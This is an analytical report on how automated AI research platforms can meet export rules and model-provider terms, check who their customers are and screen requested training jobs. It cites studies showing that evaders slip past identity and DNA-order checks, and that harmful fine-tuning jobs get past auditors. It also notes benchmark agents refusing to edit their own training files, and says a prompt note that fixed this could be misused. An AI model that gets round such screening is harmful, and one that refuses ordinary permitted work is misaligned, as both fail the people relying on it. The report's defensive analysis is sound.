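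Two jobs for the same customer on the same chips can therefore have different legal status. ByteDance, for instance, runs social media services and also develops large language models. A data centre can learn from an ownership check that the company is Chinese, but not whether a particular job is exempt, so task screening is part of complying with the law.

Task screening may be difficult to do well. A conventional recommender learns from records of what people clicked, bought or watched, and outputs a ranking. Many newer ones borrow the architecture of language models, and some use a language model to interpret product descriptions or reviews. If a customer asked a research platform to improve its shop's recommendations, the agent might decide to start by pretraining a language model on a huge collection of text. The stated goal would still be commercial recommendation, but the model could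 be useful for many other things.

The cautious approach would be to treat only the final ranking model as exempt. A platform that relies on the exemption needs at least to record what each large job trained and on which data, and to reassess whether the exemption applies when the agent changes its plan. A description the customer gave when opening the account would be poor evidence a year later.

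### Pooling many customers in one data centre

Many platforms will serve all their customers from one pool of GPUs to keep the machines busy. For example, a London company might have 5,000 H100s in a Frankfurt data centre and a scheduler that can put any job on any free chip. On a typical day, its customers with Chinese parent companies might together run 300 one-GPU experiments, which comes to 4.7 million in total processing performance (TPP).

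No single customer is close to the threshold, so the platform is unlikely to exceed it if the Bureau counts each customer separately. Morrison Foerster describes a limit on computing supplied to restricted "companies", which suggests adding their use together. The Bureau's background discussion is less clear, since it refers at one point to access for "an entity". A careful platform would assume the combined count, which exceeds the threshold when about 760 such experiments run at once.

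A second ambiguity is whether "access" covers only the GPUs a customer is using or all those the scheduler might assign. On the broader reading, a Chinese customer running one experiment would have access to the entire pool, 79 million TPP. This seems stricter than the Bureau could have intended, but Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves restricted companies from the rest.

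For the Frankfurt platform, that could mean setting aside 500 GPUs, or 7.9 million TPP, and running restricted companies' jobs only on those. This stays below the threshold on either reading. It would waste some capacity and make those customers wait when the GPUs are all in use, but it is much cheaper than refusing them all. The platform would also need to know the ultimate parent of every customer, including those who spend $100.

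If a different company operates the data centre, it sees only one customer, the platform, with an address in London. Since the rule covers indirect access, the operator can't check only the platform. It will probably ask the platform to disclose its restricted customers' total use, or to promise in the contract to have no such customers. The chip supplier may ask the operator for a similar promise. Many platforms may first encounter the rule in a contract, long before they hear from the government.

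Location also affects the supply of chips. The Bureau now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. A Malaysian platform would face this requirement even if it had no Chinese customers. Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the Bureau receives the necessary reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

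### Controls with no minimum size

A platform that stays below 12,000,000 TPP still has to comply with sanctions. US persons generally may not do business with people or companies on the US Treasury's main sanctions list, or with any company in which listed persons together own at least 50%. The ban covers services as well as goods, so running a single $100 experiment for a sanctioned customer could be a violation. The Treasury can impose civil penalties even on a company that did not know the customer was sanctioned. Broad embargoes on Cuba, Iran and North Korea also restrict most services to customers there, even those not on the list.

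The Commerce Department's Entity List covers less of what a platform does. It requires a licence to supply listed parties with goods, software or technology that fall under the export regulations. On the reasoning of the 2009 opinion, letting a listed company run code on a remote machine did not supply it with any of these. Giving the company the results could be different, because a research platform usually finishes a project by handing over files, such as scripts and a trained model, and sending a file abroad can be an export. Much open-source code falls outside the regulations because it is published, but that exclusion does not cover code that an agent has just written for one customer.

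The list can also lag behind events. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying US computing to Chinese customers, on 23 November 2026, along with six other Southeast Asian entities. A platform that checked the list in October would not have found Megaspeed. Officials had stalled the designation for months, according to reports that Rhodium cites.

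Searching the list only for exact names is also risky because it can miss companies owned by listed ones. In September 2025 the Bureau extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, but it suspended the extension that November, initially for a year. Such ownership may therefore again be enough to require a licence.

US persons need a licence to support certain weapons programmes or military-intelligence users abroad, even if no controlled chip changes hands. "Support" includes performing a service that they know may help. In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, the Bureau applied these older controls to AI. It warned that a licence may be needed to supply advanced chips to a cloud provider, or for a US person to assist with training a model. The warning covers both activities when the supplier or person knows that the model is for a company from a D:5 country or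 Macau and will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

That guidance has no computing threshold, so it could apply to fine-tuning a small model. It can also apply to a US company that supplies only the agent and owns no GPUs, which the 2024 proposal and section 744.24 would mostly not cover. Knowledge is difficult to prove because few customers will write "military intelligence" in the goal, and a platform would have to recognise the purpose from the data, the code or the customer's other business.

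### Restrictions on the models themselves

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a US export control category for the weights of closed models trained with the most computation. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November rule removes the category. A trained model can still be subject to other export controls, but the control list no longer has an entry specifically for weights.

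A much blunter directive in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, a platform would have to find out the citizenship of each person who uses the models, whereas the November rule, Section 744.24, concerns where a company is headquartered. A Boston company with no foreign owners would pass the headquarters test, but any engineers there who were foreign nationals would still be barred under the directive.

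Few services collect their users' citizenship, and a company account does not show the citizenship of the person using it. Agents make the problem worse, because a customer may never choose or even see the model that does the work. A platform would need to check every user's citizenship, or switch the agent to another model for anyone who had not proved theirs.

Citizenship is also a crude measure of risk. A citizenship bar excludes a Canadian who studies AI safety at a US university but admits an American who runs a front company for a Chinese buyer. Its advantage over the chip rule is that it directly restricts access to a capable model, however little computing the user needs. If a platform's agents can do useful work for $100, a limit on chips may fail to control that access.

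### The case for the November rule and the case against it

Supporters see the rule as overdue. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the end of loopholes that China had exploited "for years". The argument from consistency is strong. If the United States refuses to sell a company a chip because of what the company might train on it, letting the company rent the same chip in Malaysia defeats the purpose.

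Rhodium describes one camp of supporters, including Anthropic, that expects AI to speed up its own development and thinks the United States has only a limited time to use its lead in computing. On this view, American companies can slow down for safety only if Chinese companies do too.

Opponents answer that controls encourage China to build its own chips. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, has long argued that it is better to keep China dependent on American computing. Rhodium's projections show how much this disagreement matters. They compare the computing installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies in 2030, under two policies and two assumptions about China's chip industry.

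| Chinese chip production | US lead if Washington makes deals on access | US lead if Washington enforces tight controls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expands slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Expands quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

Tight controls produce a larger lead in both rows. But if the controls themselves cause Chinese production to expand quickly, the top left should be compared with the bottom right, and the lead is five times in each. In that case, the controls would not have increased the lead by 2030, although Rhodium expects them to double it in 2027, from six times to twelve. These figures also assume action against smuggling and an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, so they don't isolate the effect of the remote-access rule. Rhodium thinks a muddled course between the two policies is most likely, but concludes that either policy requires closing off smuggling and unregulated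 remote access.

Lawyers have raised more practical objections. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up computing as issues for industry to comment on. The firm also says the Bureau's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that served Chinese companies are "contestable". Those projects went ahead while the 2009 and 2014 opinions were the Bureau's public position, and their operators would understandably resent learning later that they may have broken the law.

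The Bureau made the rule binding before asking for comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export rule. A long consultation would have given Chinese companies time to reserve more capacity abroad. But without one, operators of shared data centres had no chance to point out problems before the rule took effect, for example that "access" is hard to define in a shared data centre.

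Congress could give controls on remote access a firmer legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control access to listed technology over a network as it controls exports, without relying on its controls over shipping the chips to a data centre. The new controls could cover Chinese customers of data centres inside the United States. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It was still not law in mid-November, when Reuters' sources said Chinese companies feared that the scandal around Huang would give it new momentum. The Senate does not appear to have acted on it since, and if it still hasn't when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

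## How can a platform establish who its customer is?

All of these rules assume that a platform knows whose experiments it is running. The checks it can use to find out range from ones that take seconds to ones that may occupy a compliance officer for days. A customer can pass several of them and still be someone the platform isn't allowed to serve.

### Email, card and passport

Clicking a link in a confirmation email proves that someone can read the inbox. An address at a university or company adds a little evidence of identity, because the institution once gave that person an account, but graduates often keep theirs for years.

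A payment card is some evidence of a customer's identity, because the bank that issued it normally had to identify the cardholder. But the platform learns only that the charge went through. If the card is stolen, its owner may take weeks to notice, and by then an experiment that takes 40 hours on one GPU could be finished.

Cloud companies generally ask small customers for little more than this. Amazon Web Services, the largest of them, has long asked for an email address, a telephone number that it confirms with a code, and a card. Some smaller GPU rental sites require only an email address and prepaid credit. Scrutiny tends to increase with the amount of computing. A customer spending $100 on an experiment may never deal with a person, but new Amazon customers usually have to request a higher quota before they can rent the most powerful GPUs, and providers tend to sell large clusters through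 a sales team and a written contract.

Checking a government identity document costs a little more. Stripe, a payments company, has charged $1.50 for a check in which the customer photographs a document and takes a selfie. Software then looks for signs of forgery and compares the selfie with the photo on the document.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a typical identity check, which OpenAI may require before a customer can use certain models or features. The customer must photograph an original, unexpired identity document and sometimes take a selfie. OpenAI refuses photocopies, screenshots and digital identity cards. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, but the check doesn't reveal whether they have let somebody else use it. Customers who fail the check keep whatever access they already had.

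When an identity check works, it shows that the document looks genuine and that its holder was present, but not who employs the holder or where their money comes from. The check can also fail. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that it had passed a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check with a fake document from an online service. One case doesn't establish how often checks fail, and both the defences and the tools for making convincing images have changed since then.

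Strict rules about photographs also reject honest applicants. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user called ryanlldridge said they submitted a screen capture of an identity document, were rejected, and then found that their organisation could not apply again. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result and that it won't give further details of a decision, though some applicants can retry or appeal.

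### Does the company exist, and who set it up?

When OpenAI introduced its "Verified Organization" status in April 2025, it asked organizations for one person's government identity document, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). This ties a person to the account but proves very little about the organization that employs them.

OpenAI now has a separate verification process for businesses. Applicants should be ready to provide the organisation's legal name, address, contact information, tax or registration number and official documents, along with proof that they may act for it. They must also describe what the organisation does or how it intends to use OpenAI. OpenAI may check the answers against government registration or tax records and do "compliance or risk screening". The list of what to have ready doesn't include the owners' names,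 although OpenAI might look for them during screening. Depending on the product, a customer may need business verification, identity verification or both.

A match with the official register proves that the company exists, but front companies often have genuine papers too. The value of a registration therefore depends partly on whether whoever formed the company checked the identity of the client requesting it.

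Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this in *Global Shell Games* (2012). They studied corporate service providers, which set up companies for other people and are required by international standards to establish their customers' identities. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to form a company confidentially, and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 providers in 182 countries. Some emails came from a customer in a low-risk country, while others suggested a link to corruption or terrorism, cited the international rules, or offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers assigned these versions to providers at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording.

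In 48% of the replies, providers did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents at all. Providers in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding providers of the rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. Providers demanded certified documents much less often when the customer offered a premium. They were warier of the apparent terrorist. Fewer of them answered the customer with a possible link to corruption, but those that did were less likely than usual to demand certified documents.

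These percentages describe replies, so they leave out the many providers that never answered, some of which may have been suspicious. The researchers also stopped short of buying the companies, and a provider that asked for nothing in its first email might have asked later. Even so, an evader needs only one careless provider. If each one that answers has an independent 22% chance of asking for no documents, the chance of finding at least one among ten is

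$$1 - 0.78^{10} \approx 0.92$$

A research platform that checks its customers carefully may protect itself from liability, but a determined customer can still get the work done elsewhere if several competitors are careless.

In this experiment, paperwork from companies in tax havens was, on average, better evidence of who the customer is than paperwork from Delaware companies. A platform should therefore also hesitate to treat a company from a tax haven as suspicious and one from Delaware as safe.

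A later undercover test had a similar outcome, though it was much smaller and had no random assignment. For *Lowering the Bar* (2016), an investigator from the campaign group Global Witness visited 13 New York law firms, posing as the adviser to an African minister with suspicious money to move. Lawyers at 12 of the firms suggested ways to move it. These were preliminary meetings, and none of the firms took on the client.

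Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of AI companies or GPU rental firms, so outsiders don't know how often their checks let the wrong customer through. A platform could roughly estimate its own rate by paying testers to apply under prepared identities, which would cost far less than a compliance department.

### Who owns the company?

Finding the beneficial owners is harder because there is often no reliable record of them. Britain has a public register of people who hold more than 25% of a company or otherwise control it, but only began requiring them to verify their identities in November 2025. The United States has a database of owners, but it was never public, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting to it. For a Delaware company, a platform may have to rely mostly on the customer's own declaration and whatever supporting documents it can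 obtain.

Anthropic makes ownership a condition of access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version in force since 12 November 2026, forbids anyone to provide others, "including end users", with access in breach of a separate Supported Regions Policy. The ownership rule is in that second document. As Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) summarises it, the rule excludes:

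- people who are physically in an unsupported region, such as China or Russia
- companies registered in one, along with their employees, even those working elsewhere
- companies anywhere in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake, directly or indirectly

Several Russian outlets reported this as a new ban in November, but Meduza found that November's regions page was identical to May's. The ownership test dates from September 2025, when Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the restrictions to organisations subject to control from places such as China, including any company "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies headquartered there. A lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* called it the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. An Anthropic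 executive estimated the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

A company can control a firm indirectly even when its share of the firm works out to less than half. Suppose a Chinese group owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a Dublin firm. Multiplying the stakes gives the group 36% of the Dublin firm, but the group still controls it, because the group can outvote the holding company's other shareholders and the holding company can outvote the Dublin firm's. Anthropic's rule covers control as well as ownership, so it almost certainly excludes the Dublin firm. If a platform asked only whether a Chinese shareholder owns more than 50% of the firm, the firm could truthfully answer "no".

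The platform therefore has to follow the chain up to the ultimate parent. For larger companies, it can start with the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that firms obtain mostly to trade in financial markets. The code's public record can name the ultimate parent, defined there as the company whose accounts include the subsidiary's. Small firms seldom have a code, and some companies with one give a reason for not naming a parent.

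A platform also can't assume that one ownership check will satisfy every regulator and model provider. A Singapore company whose majority owner is a private individual in Shanghai has no Chinese parent company, so it may well pass the export rule's headquarters test, but it fails Anthropic's test.

Passports are a poor way to enforce a rule about location and control because they show only citizenship. A Chinese citizen who lives in London and works for a British-owned company, for example, is eligible to use Claude. Anthropic began asking some users for a government document and a selfie in April 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), such requests can follow access from an unsupported region or unauthorised resale. Some users said that Anthropic closed their accounts after they showed a Chinese passport, while others kept their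 accounts. One user said that Anthropic approved them on 31 October, reviewed them again on 12 November and then blocked their access.

These are users' own accounts, and people who lose access are more likely to post about it. Anthropic may also have had other evidence, such as where they had logged in. It had published no totals for checks or closures by 12 November, so there is no way to calculate an error rate. For a platform that wants to apply the rule accurately, proof of address and of employment would be more useful than nationality. (Nationality is exactly what it would have needed under the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.)

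### Who is using a reseller's account?

A reseller can pass every check described so far without the platform knowing who is giving the instructions. The proposed cloud rule would have required foreign resellers to identify their own customers. Model providers are now adding a similar requirement to their terms.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, require prior review and approval for any service that "enables third parties to directly access OpenAI models". OpenAI's examples include model routers, which send each request to one of several models, and AI gateways, which handle a customer's traffic to models. An application does not need approval "solely because" it uses OpenAI's models to power its own features.

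Informal resale is a large business in China. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) describes relay services that sell access to American models, some at 5% to 30% of the official price because they use pools of cheap accounts. Information about the holder of a pooled account does not help OpenAI or Anthropic identify the people using it. In an audit that Huxiu cites, 45.83% of tests failed to confirm that a relay was supplying the model it advertised.

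The approval requirement probably doesn't apply to an automated research platform in the simplest case, where a customer types a goal, the agent uses a GPT model to help decide what to try next, and the customer receives code, results and perhaps a trained model. GPT is powering a feature of the platform there, much as it might in an accounting program.

The exception is less secure when the experiment itself uses the model. A customer might ask the agent to send GPT 10,000 of their own prompts and return all the answers, which is a normal way to evaluate a model. The platform then does what a gateway does, with an agent in the middle. The same is true if it gives customers a sandbox where their code can call GPT through the platform's key, or a chat window for the model. The word "solely" suggests that a platform with such features can't rely on the exception just because it also has a research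 agent. OpenAI hasn't said how it would treat these cases, so a platform that allows them would be sensible to ask for approval or to limit what customers can send directly to the model.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), an approved service must keep its safeguards up to OpenAI's standard, investigate possible violations, fix any problems it finds and keep enforcement consistent between services. Huxiu interprets consistent enforcement to mean that a user banned by one service must not be able to continue on another. If that reading is right, an approved platform needs some lasting form of identity to recognise a banned person who signs up with a new email address. Huxiu expects that b.ai, a relay founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun that has over two million users and accepts anonymous payment, would have to change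 its business model substantially or give up GPT.

Platforms that need no approval still have to follow the rest of the policy, including a rule that is directly relevant to research agents. OpenAI's customers may not use its models to prepare or select training data, or to give feedback used in training, for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models". OpenAI applies this to work done "for another party", even if whoever does the work never trains the resulting model. An agent running on GPT can therefore label photographs for a customer's defect detector. But if it filters text for a customer who plans to sell a general chatbot, the platform itself has probably broken the policy, unless its agreement with OpenAI permits the work. The platform can't tell these jobs apart without asking what the finished model is for.

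Anthropic's wording is broader and forbids using Claude's outputs to train "an AI model" without prior authorisation, even if the model doesn't compete with Claude. Read literally, that includes the defect detector if Claude supplies the labels. A platform whose agents can switch between providers would have to record which model produced each piece of training data.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also bind both a business customer and that customer's users to the Supported Regions Policy. A research platform built on Claude therefore has to consider where its own customers are and who controls them, even where no government requires it to. The usage policy prohibits giving access to anyone Anthropic has banned, although a platform has no obvious way to find out who they are.

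All of this depends on the platform knowing that a customer is a reseller. It can ask at sign-up and make resale without permission a breach of contract. But a customer who intends to lend out or resell the account will lie, and documents collected at sign-up will not expose the lie.

### Verified customers with harmful requests

Suppose a small biotechnology company passes every identity check. Its registration is genuine, its owners all live in Boston and have proved who they are, and the scientist who opens the account has a valid passport. The company asks an agent to train a model that predicts which mutations help a virus escape antibodies. Vaccine developers want such predictions to prepare for new variants, but someone trying to defeat a vaccine would want them too. The scientist might also be acting alone, without the owners' knowledge.

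Verification still helps, because it gives investigators a name and makes a ban harder to evade. People with a reputation or a company to lose may also be more careful when the platform knows who they are. But much of this helps only after the harm is done, and a person's first harmful request comes from an account with a clean record. The platform has to decide whether to run that request by looking at the data, the code and what the finished model will be able to do.

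## How can a platform judge a requested experiment before it runs?

Before the biotechnology company's job uses any GPU time, the platform can review the customer's stated goal and the plan and code that the agent produces within minutes. The platform usually also knows the training data and the base model (the existing model that the job will train further). It can estimate the computing required and ask what the customer will do with the result.

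| What the platform can inspect | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | The purpose, including an openly prohibited one | The customer may lie or leave out the part that matters |
| Agent's plan | The order of the steps and the measure of success | The agent revises it as results come in |
| Code | What the first job will do | The same script can train a model on almost anything |
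| Dataset | The behaviour that the model will learn | Examples that look harmless can teach harmful behaviour |
| Base model | Roughly how capable the result could be | A weak general model can become dangerous in a narrow field |
| Computing budget | The scale of the work | Fine-tuning is cheap whatever its purpose |
| Intended release | Who will be able to use the result | The customer can change plans after downloading the weights |

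The stated goal is the easiest of these to change, and it may sway an AI reviewer. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) asked five models to build experiments on other AI models, some of which gave the subject an impossible task. The models took protective steps, such as refusing or giving the subject a way to leave, in 3% of cases when the purpose was to measure cheating, 33% when it was to measure emotional instability, and 43% when the user was just curious to watch. This evidence is indirect, because the figures come from separate experiments and concern the welfare of AI systems rather than misuse. But rewriting a goal takes little effort, so a platform should expect dishonest customers to do it.

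The base model and the intended release are more useful for judging how much harm a job could do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may need to do a new safety assessment if it opens a model to fine-tuning or releases its weights. A fine-tuned version of a model below OpenAI's "High" capability threshold ordinarily needs no extra safeguards, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. A research platform could use the same reasoning. The virus request might well fall under the exception, because its dataset could teach the model a skill it lacked.

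### Topics, thresholds and classifiers

The simplest check is a list of topics that need approval. A platform might send every job that involves pathogens or malware to a reviewer, or restrict a whole field, as Anthropic did with frontier model development. Honest customers can read such a rule and know whether it applies to them. However, the rule stops vaccine developers as well as attackers, and it misses a dangerous job if the customer describes the job in ordinary words.

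Computing thresholds are harder to talk one's way around, because the platform itself assigns the GPUs. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed for training as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each therefore takes about

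$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{7} = 4.2 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations}$$

An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed would finish the job in about 18 minutes, for less than a dollar. A threshold low enough to flag this job would flag almost every job on the platform. Thresholds can therefore help find large training runs, but not the misuse of small models.

A classifier can score an experiment's goal, plan or code for risk, and the platform stops any job that scores above a cut-off it chooses. A lower cut-off stops more harmful jobs but also more legitimate ones. The cheapest alternative is to add no classifier and rely on the agent's language model to refuse harmful requests.

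A platform without separate safety checks may reject very few high-risk requests. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several research systems, each running on four different models, on 240 high-risk research tasks from six scientific fields. The AI Scientist framework rejected between 0% and 2% of the tasks. SafeScientist, which adds separate safety checks at different stages, rejected 85% to 90%. The team's own system, also called SciTrace, carries warnings forward from one stage to the next and rejected 92% to 95%. The models were old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so newer ones may refuse more. Every task was high-risk, so the rejection rates don't show how often the same checks would stop harmless research.

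The AI Scientist's poor result fits a warning in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, that a model's safety in chat is not valid evidence about the safety of a research system built on it. The tools that make an agent productive also undermine the safety guarantees established in chat.

Google had a much better result with its Co-Scientist, which proposes scientific hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which the system passed every check on 1,200 adversarial research goals and just over 2,000 safe ones. These were written goals on biomedical and other scientific topics. A hazardous goal in biology is probably easier to recognize than a hazardous training script that never mentions a subject.

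Agents also refuse harmless machine learning work. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of seven research tasks that each run on one GPU, some agents did not edit the training script because they thought the files were third-party code that might be malicious. The benchmark's developers then added a note to the prompt telling every agent that the files were its own. A customer with malicious files could add the same note.

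### Checking the training data

A platform can usually learn more about a fine-tuning job from its dataset than from its script. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an AI auditor that can read the dataset, question the model before and after training, run a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts and write code. It gives each job a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight harmful jobs and five benign ones, auditing each job 20 times with each combination of tools. They deliberately chose harmful jobs that get past ordinary content filters.

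| What the auditor could use | Harmful jobs caught at 1% false positives | Harmful jobs caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benchmark only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Dataset only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and questions to both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, questions and benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Checking the dataset alone is the only one of these combinations that a platform could use before training starts, and it caught fewer than a quarter of the harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate. The others need the trained model, but a research platform can still use them by finishing the training and withholding the weights until the audit is complete. This would waste some GPU time on jobs that the platform then rejects, but that hardly matters when a job costs a dollar.

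The 56.2% figure is also uncertain, because its 1% false positive rate represents one false alarm in 100 audits of only five benign jobs. If the auditor may raise no false alarms, it catches 6.2% of harmful jobs with the full set of tools and 18.1% with the dataset alone. It also ranked jobs better overall with the dataset alone. The probability that a harmful job scored higher than a benign one, counting ties as half, was 0.849 with the dataset and 0.811 with all tools. Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor, and a current model might do better on both measures.

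A platform can pass unclear cases to human reviewers, who can ask the customer for missing facts or recognise that a strange-looking job is normal in its field. But reviewers get tired, and they may see hundreds of similar jobs for every harmful one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that "human review may become perfunctory". University ethics boards may soon have the same problem, since they could receive far more proposals once AI systems write them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests automated first checks for low-risk studies that follow a template, which would leave the boards more time for the rest.

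A research platform could divide the work the same way. However, nobody appears to have published an error rate for human reviewers of machine learning jobs, so assuming they outperform the classifiers would be a guess.

### A request to reduce refusals

Suppose a customer asks an agent to make an open model with 7 billion parameters refuse less often. The customer might run a pharmacy advice service whose model won't say how much paracetamol is too much, or they might want a model that will help with fraud.

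Much of what the platform sees would be the same in both cases. The base model is the same, and the training costs under a dollar. Both customers would complain of excessive caution and measure success by a falling refusal rate. Their scripts could be identical, since each trains the model on questions paired with helpful answers. A verified company name isn't enough to tell the two customers apart either.

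It helps much more to find out which refusals the customer wants to keep. The platform can test the model on two sets of questions, one of harmless questions that sound alarming and one of questions that are actually harmful. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Version of the model | Refuses harmless questions | Refuses harmful questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 30% | 95% |
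| Excessive caution corrected | 5% | 94% |
| Safeguards removed | 1% | 4% |

If a customer reports only the middle column, the purpose of the experiment remains unclear. The platform should therefore run both tests itself before it hands over the weights.

The dataset may show the difference earlier. Training data meant to correct excessive caution would consist mostly of harmless questions, and a careful customer would add harmful ones that the model should still refuse. The platform could also offer to add such examples. The pharmacy would lose nothing by agreeing, but someone who wants the safeguards gone would have a reason to object. The risk also depends on how the customer plans to release the model. A model that answers questions only on the pharmacy's website, behind a filter, can do less damage than one that anybody can download.

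These facts can still mislead. Egler and colleagues note that benign fine-tuning sometimes weakens a model's safeguards by accident. If the pharmacy's model starts to answer harmful questions, it has become less safe, but the pharmacy may not have intended that. The platform could retrain the model with more refusals in the data and test it again. A good score on the harmful questions doesn't show that the customer is harmless either, since the benchmark alone caught only about a fifth of the harmful jobs in the audit experiment.

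Some researchers also have a good reason to remove the safeguards completely. OpenAI evaluates dangerous capabilities using versions of its models with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", because refusals may mask a model's capabilities. An outside researcher who wanted to run such an evaluation would fail every test above. In that case, the platform could train the model, run the evaluation on its own machines and return the scores without the weights.

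For a model this small, a platform could reasonably accept an unclear request. People already publish open models with refusals removed, so turning the customer away would prevent little. The same request for a much more capable model would justify withholding the weights until someone had reviewed the answers to both sets of questions.

### How DNA companies screen an order

Companies that make DNA to order offer the closest working example of checking both the customer and the task. A laboratory sends them a genetic sequence, and they make the molecule and ship it. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) points out that every order contains information about both who is buying and what they want.

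Matching a DNA sequence against known hazards is mostly automatic. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes SecureDNA, a free screening system that breaks an order into short pieces and works out which proteins they could encode. It scrambles the pieces to keep the order private and compares them with a database of hazards. It then returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied" in less time than most web pages take to load.

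A partial match is not always worrying, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives. The 2024 US framework therefore used a "Best Match" rule, under which a sequence counted as one of concern if it matched a regulated organism or toxin better than anything else. The Center for Health Security explains the rule in a compliance guide.

After a match, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, according to The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Since 2010, US guidance has extended this follow-up to the "principal users", who may not be the people placing the order. Some commenters had asked the government for a list of approved customers instead. Officials declined because companies would have had to share their customer lists and the approved list would have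 needed constant updating, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

IFP considers the sequence check the easy part and customer checks the main expense. It cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18. For research platforms, checking the project is likely to cost more than checking the customer. A basic identity check costs a dollar or two, but an expert may need hours to understand what a project is for.

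### A list of hazards, and what it depends on

DNA screening works because sequences can be matched against a list, which starts from the pathogens and toxins that governments already control. Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, ran about 1.1 million test sequences through four screening tools. The tools gave a clear consensus on 80.5% of the sequences and conflicting results on 4.4%. For the remaining 15%, there was too little evidence to decide. Among sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, the results conflicted for 8.5%.

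The list also needs maintenance. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that some tools could not reliably recognise dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned, but that after updates the tools detected 97% of them on average.

Machine learning has no official list of prohibited experiments for a platform to check requests against. The effect of a training script also depends on the dataset, the base model and how people use the result, whereas a DNA sequence does much the same thing whoever orders it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the set of harmful intents as "unknowable in advance", so nobody can specify it to a monitor.

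OpenAI's framework covers AI self-improvement, but a platform can't compare a customer's training job with the framework's "High" threshold, because that threshold describes what a finished system can do. A model reaches it if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A platform could keep a list of datasets and models it knows to be harmful, which would catch careless customers, but a determined customer can write a new dataset in an afternoon.

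A platform must also act on a match. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, ordered fragments of the genetic material for ricin toxin and the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, with law enforcement's knowledge. They used a pseudonym and gave the office address of a non-profit with no laboratory. Thirty-six companies shipped fragments, and only one of them asked for evidence of authorisation. That company had noticed the ricin but sent the influenza fragments without comment.

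The fragments were legal to sell, so the test did not cover prohibited orders, and its results can't show how many companies failed to recognise the fragments. Several members of the industry's screening consortium said they had recognised them, but that the law allowed the sale and they would lose customers by demanding authorisation. The researchers later ordered undisguised influenza fragments from eight US companies outside the consortium, and all eight shipped them, after law enforcement was due to have spoken to the companies.

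IFP says that the method of a 2025 test of DNA companies was "hotly debated", but that several unpublished studies support its general finding that screening is inadequate. Experts estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders get no screening, according to ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026).

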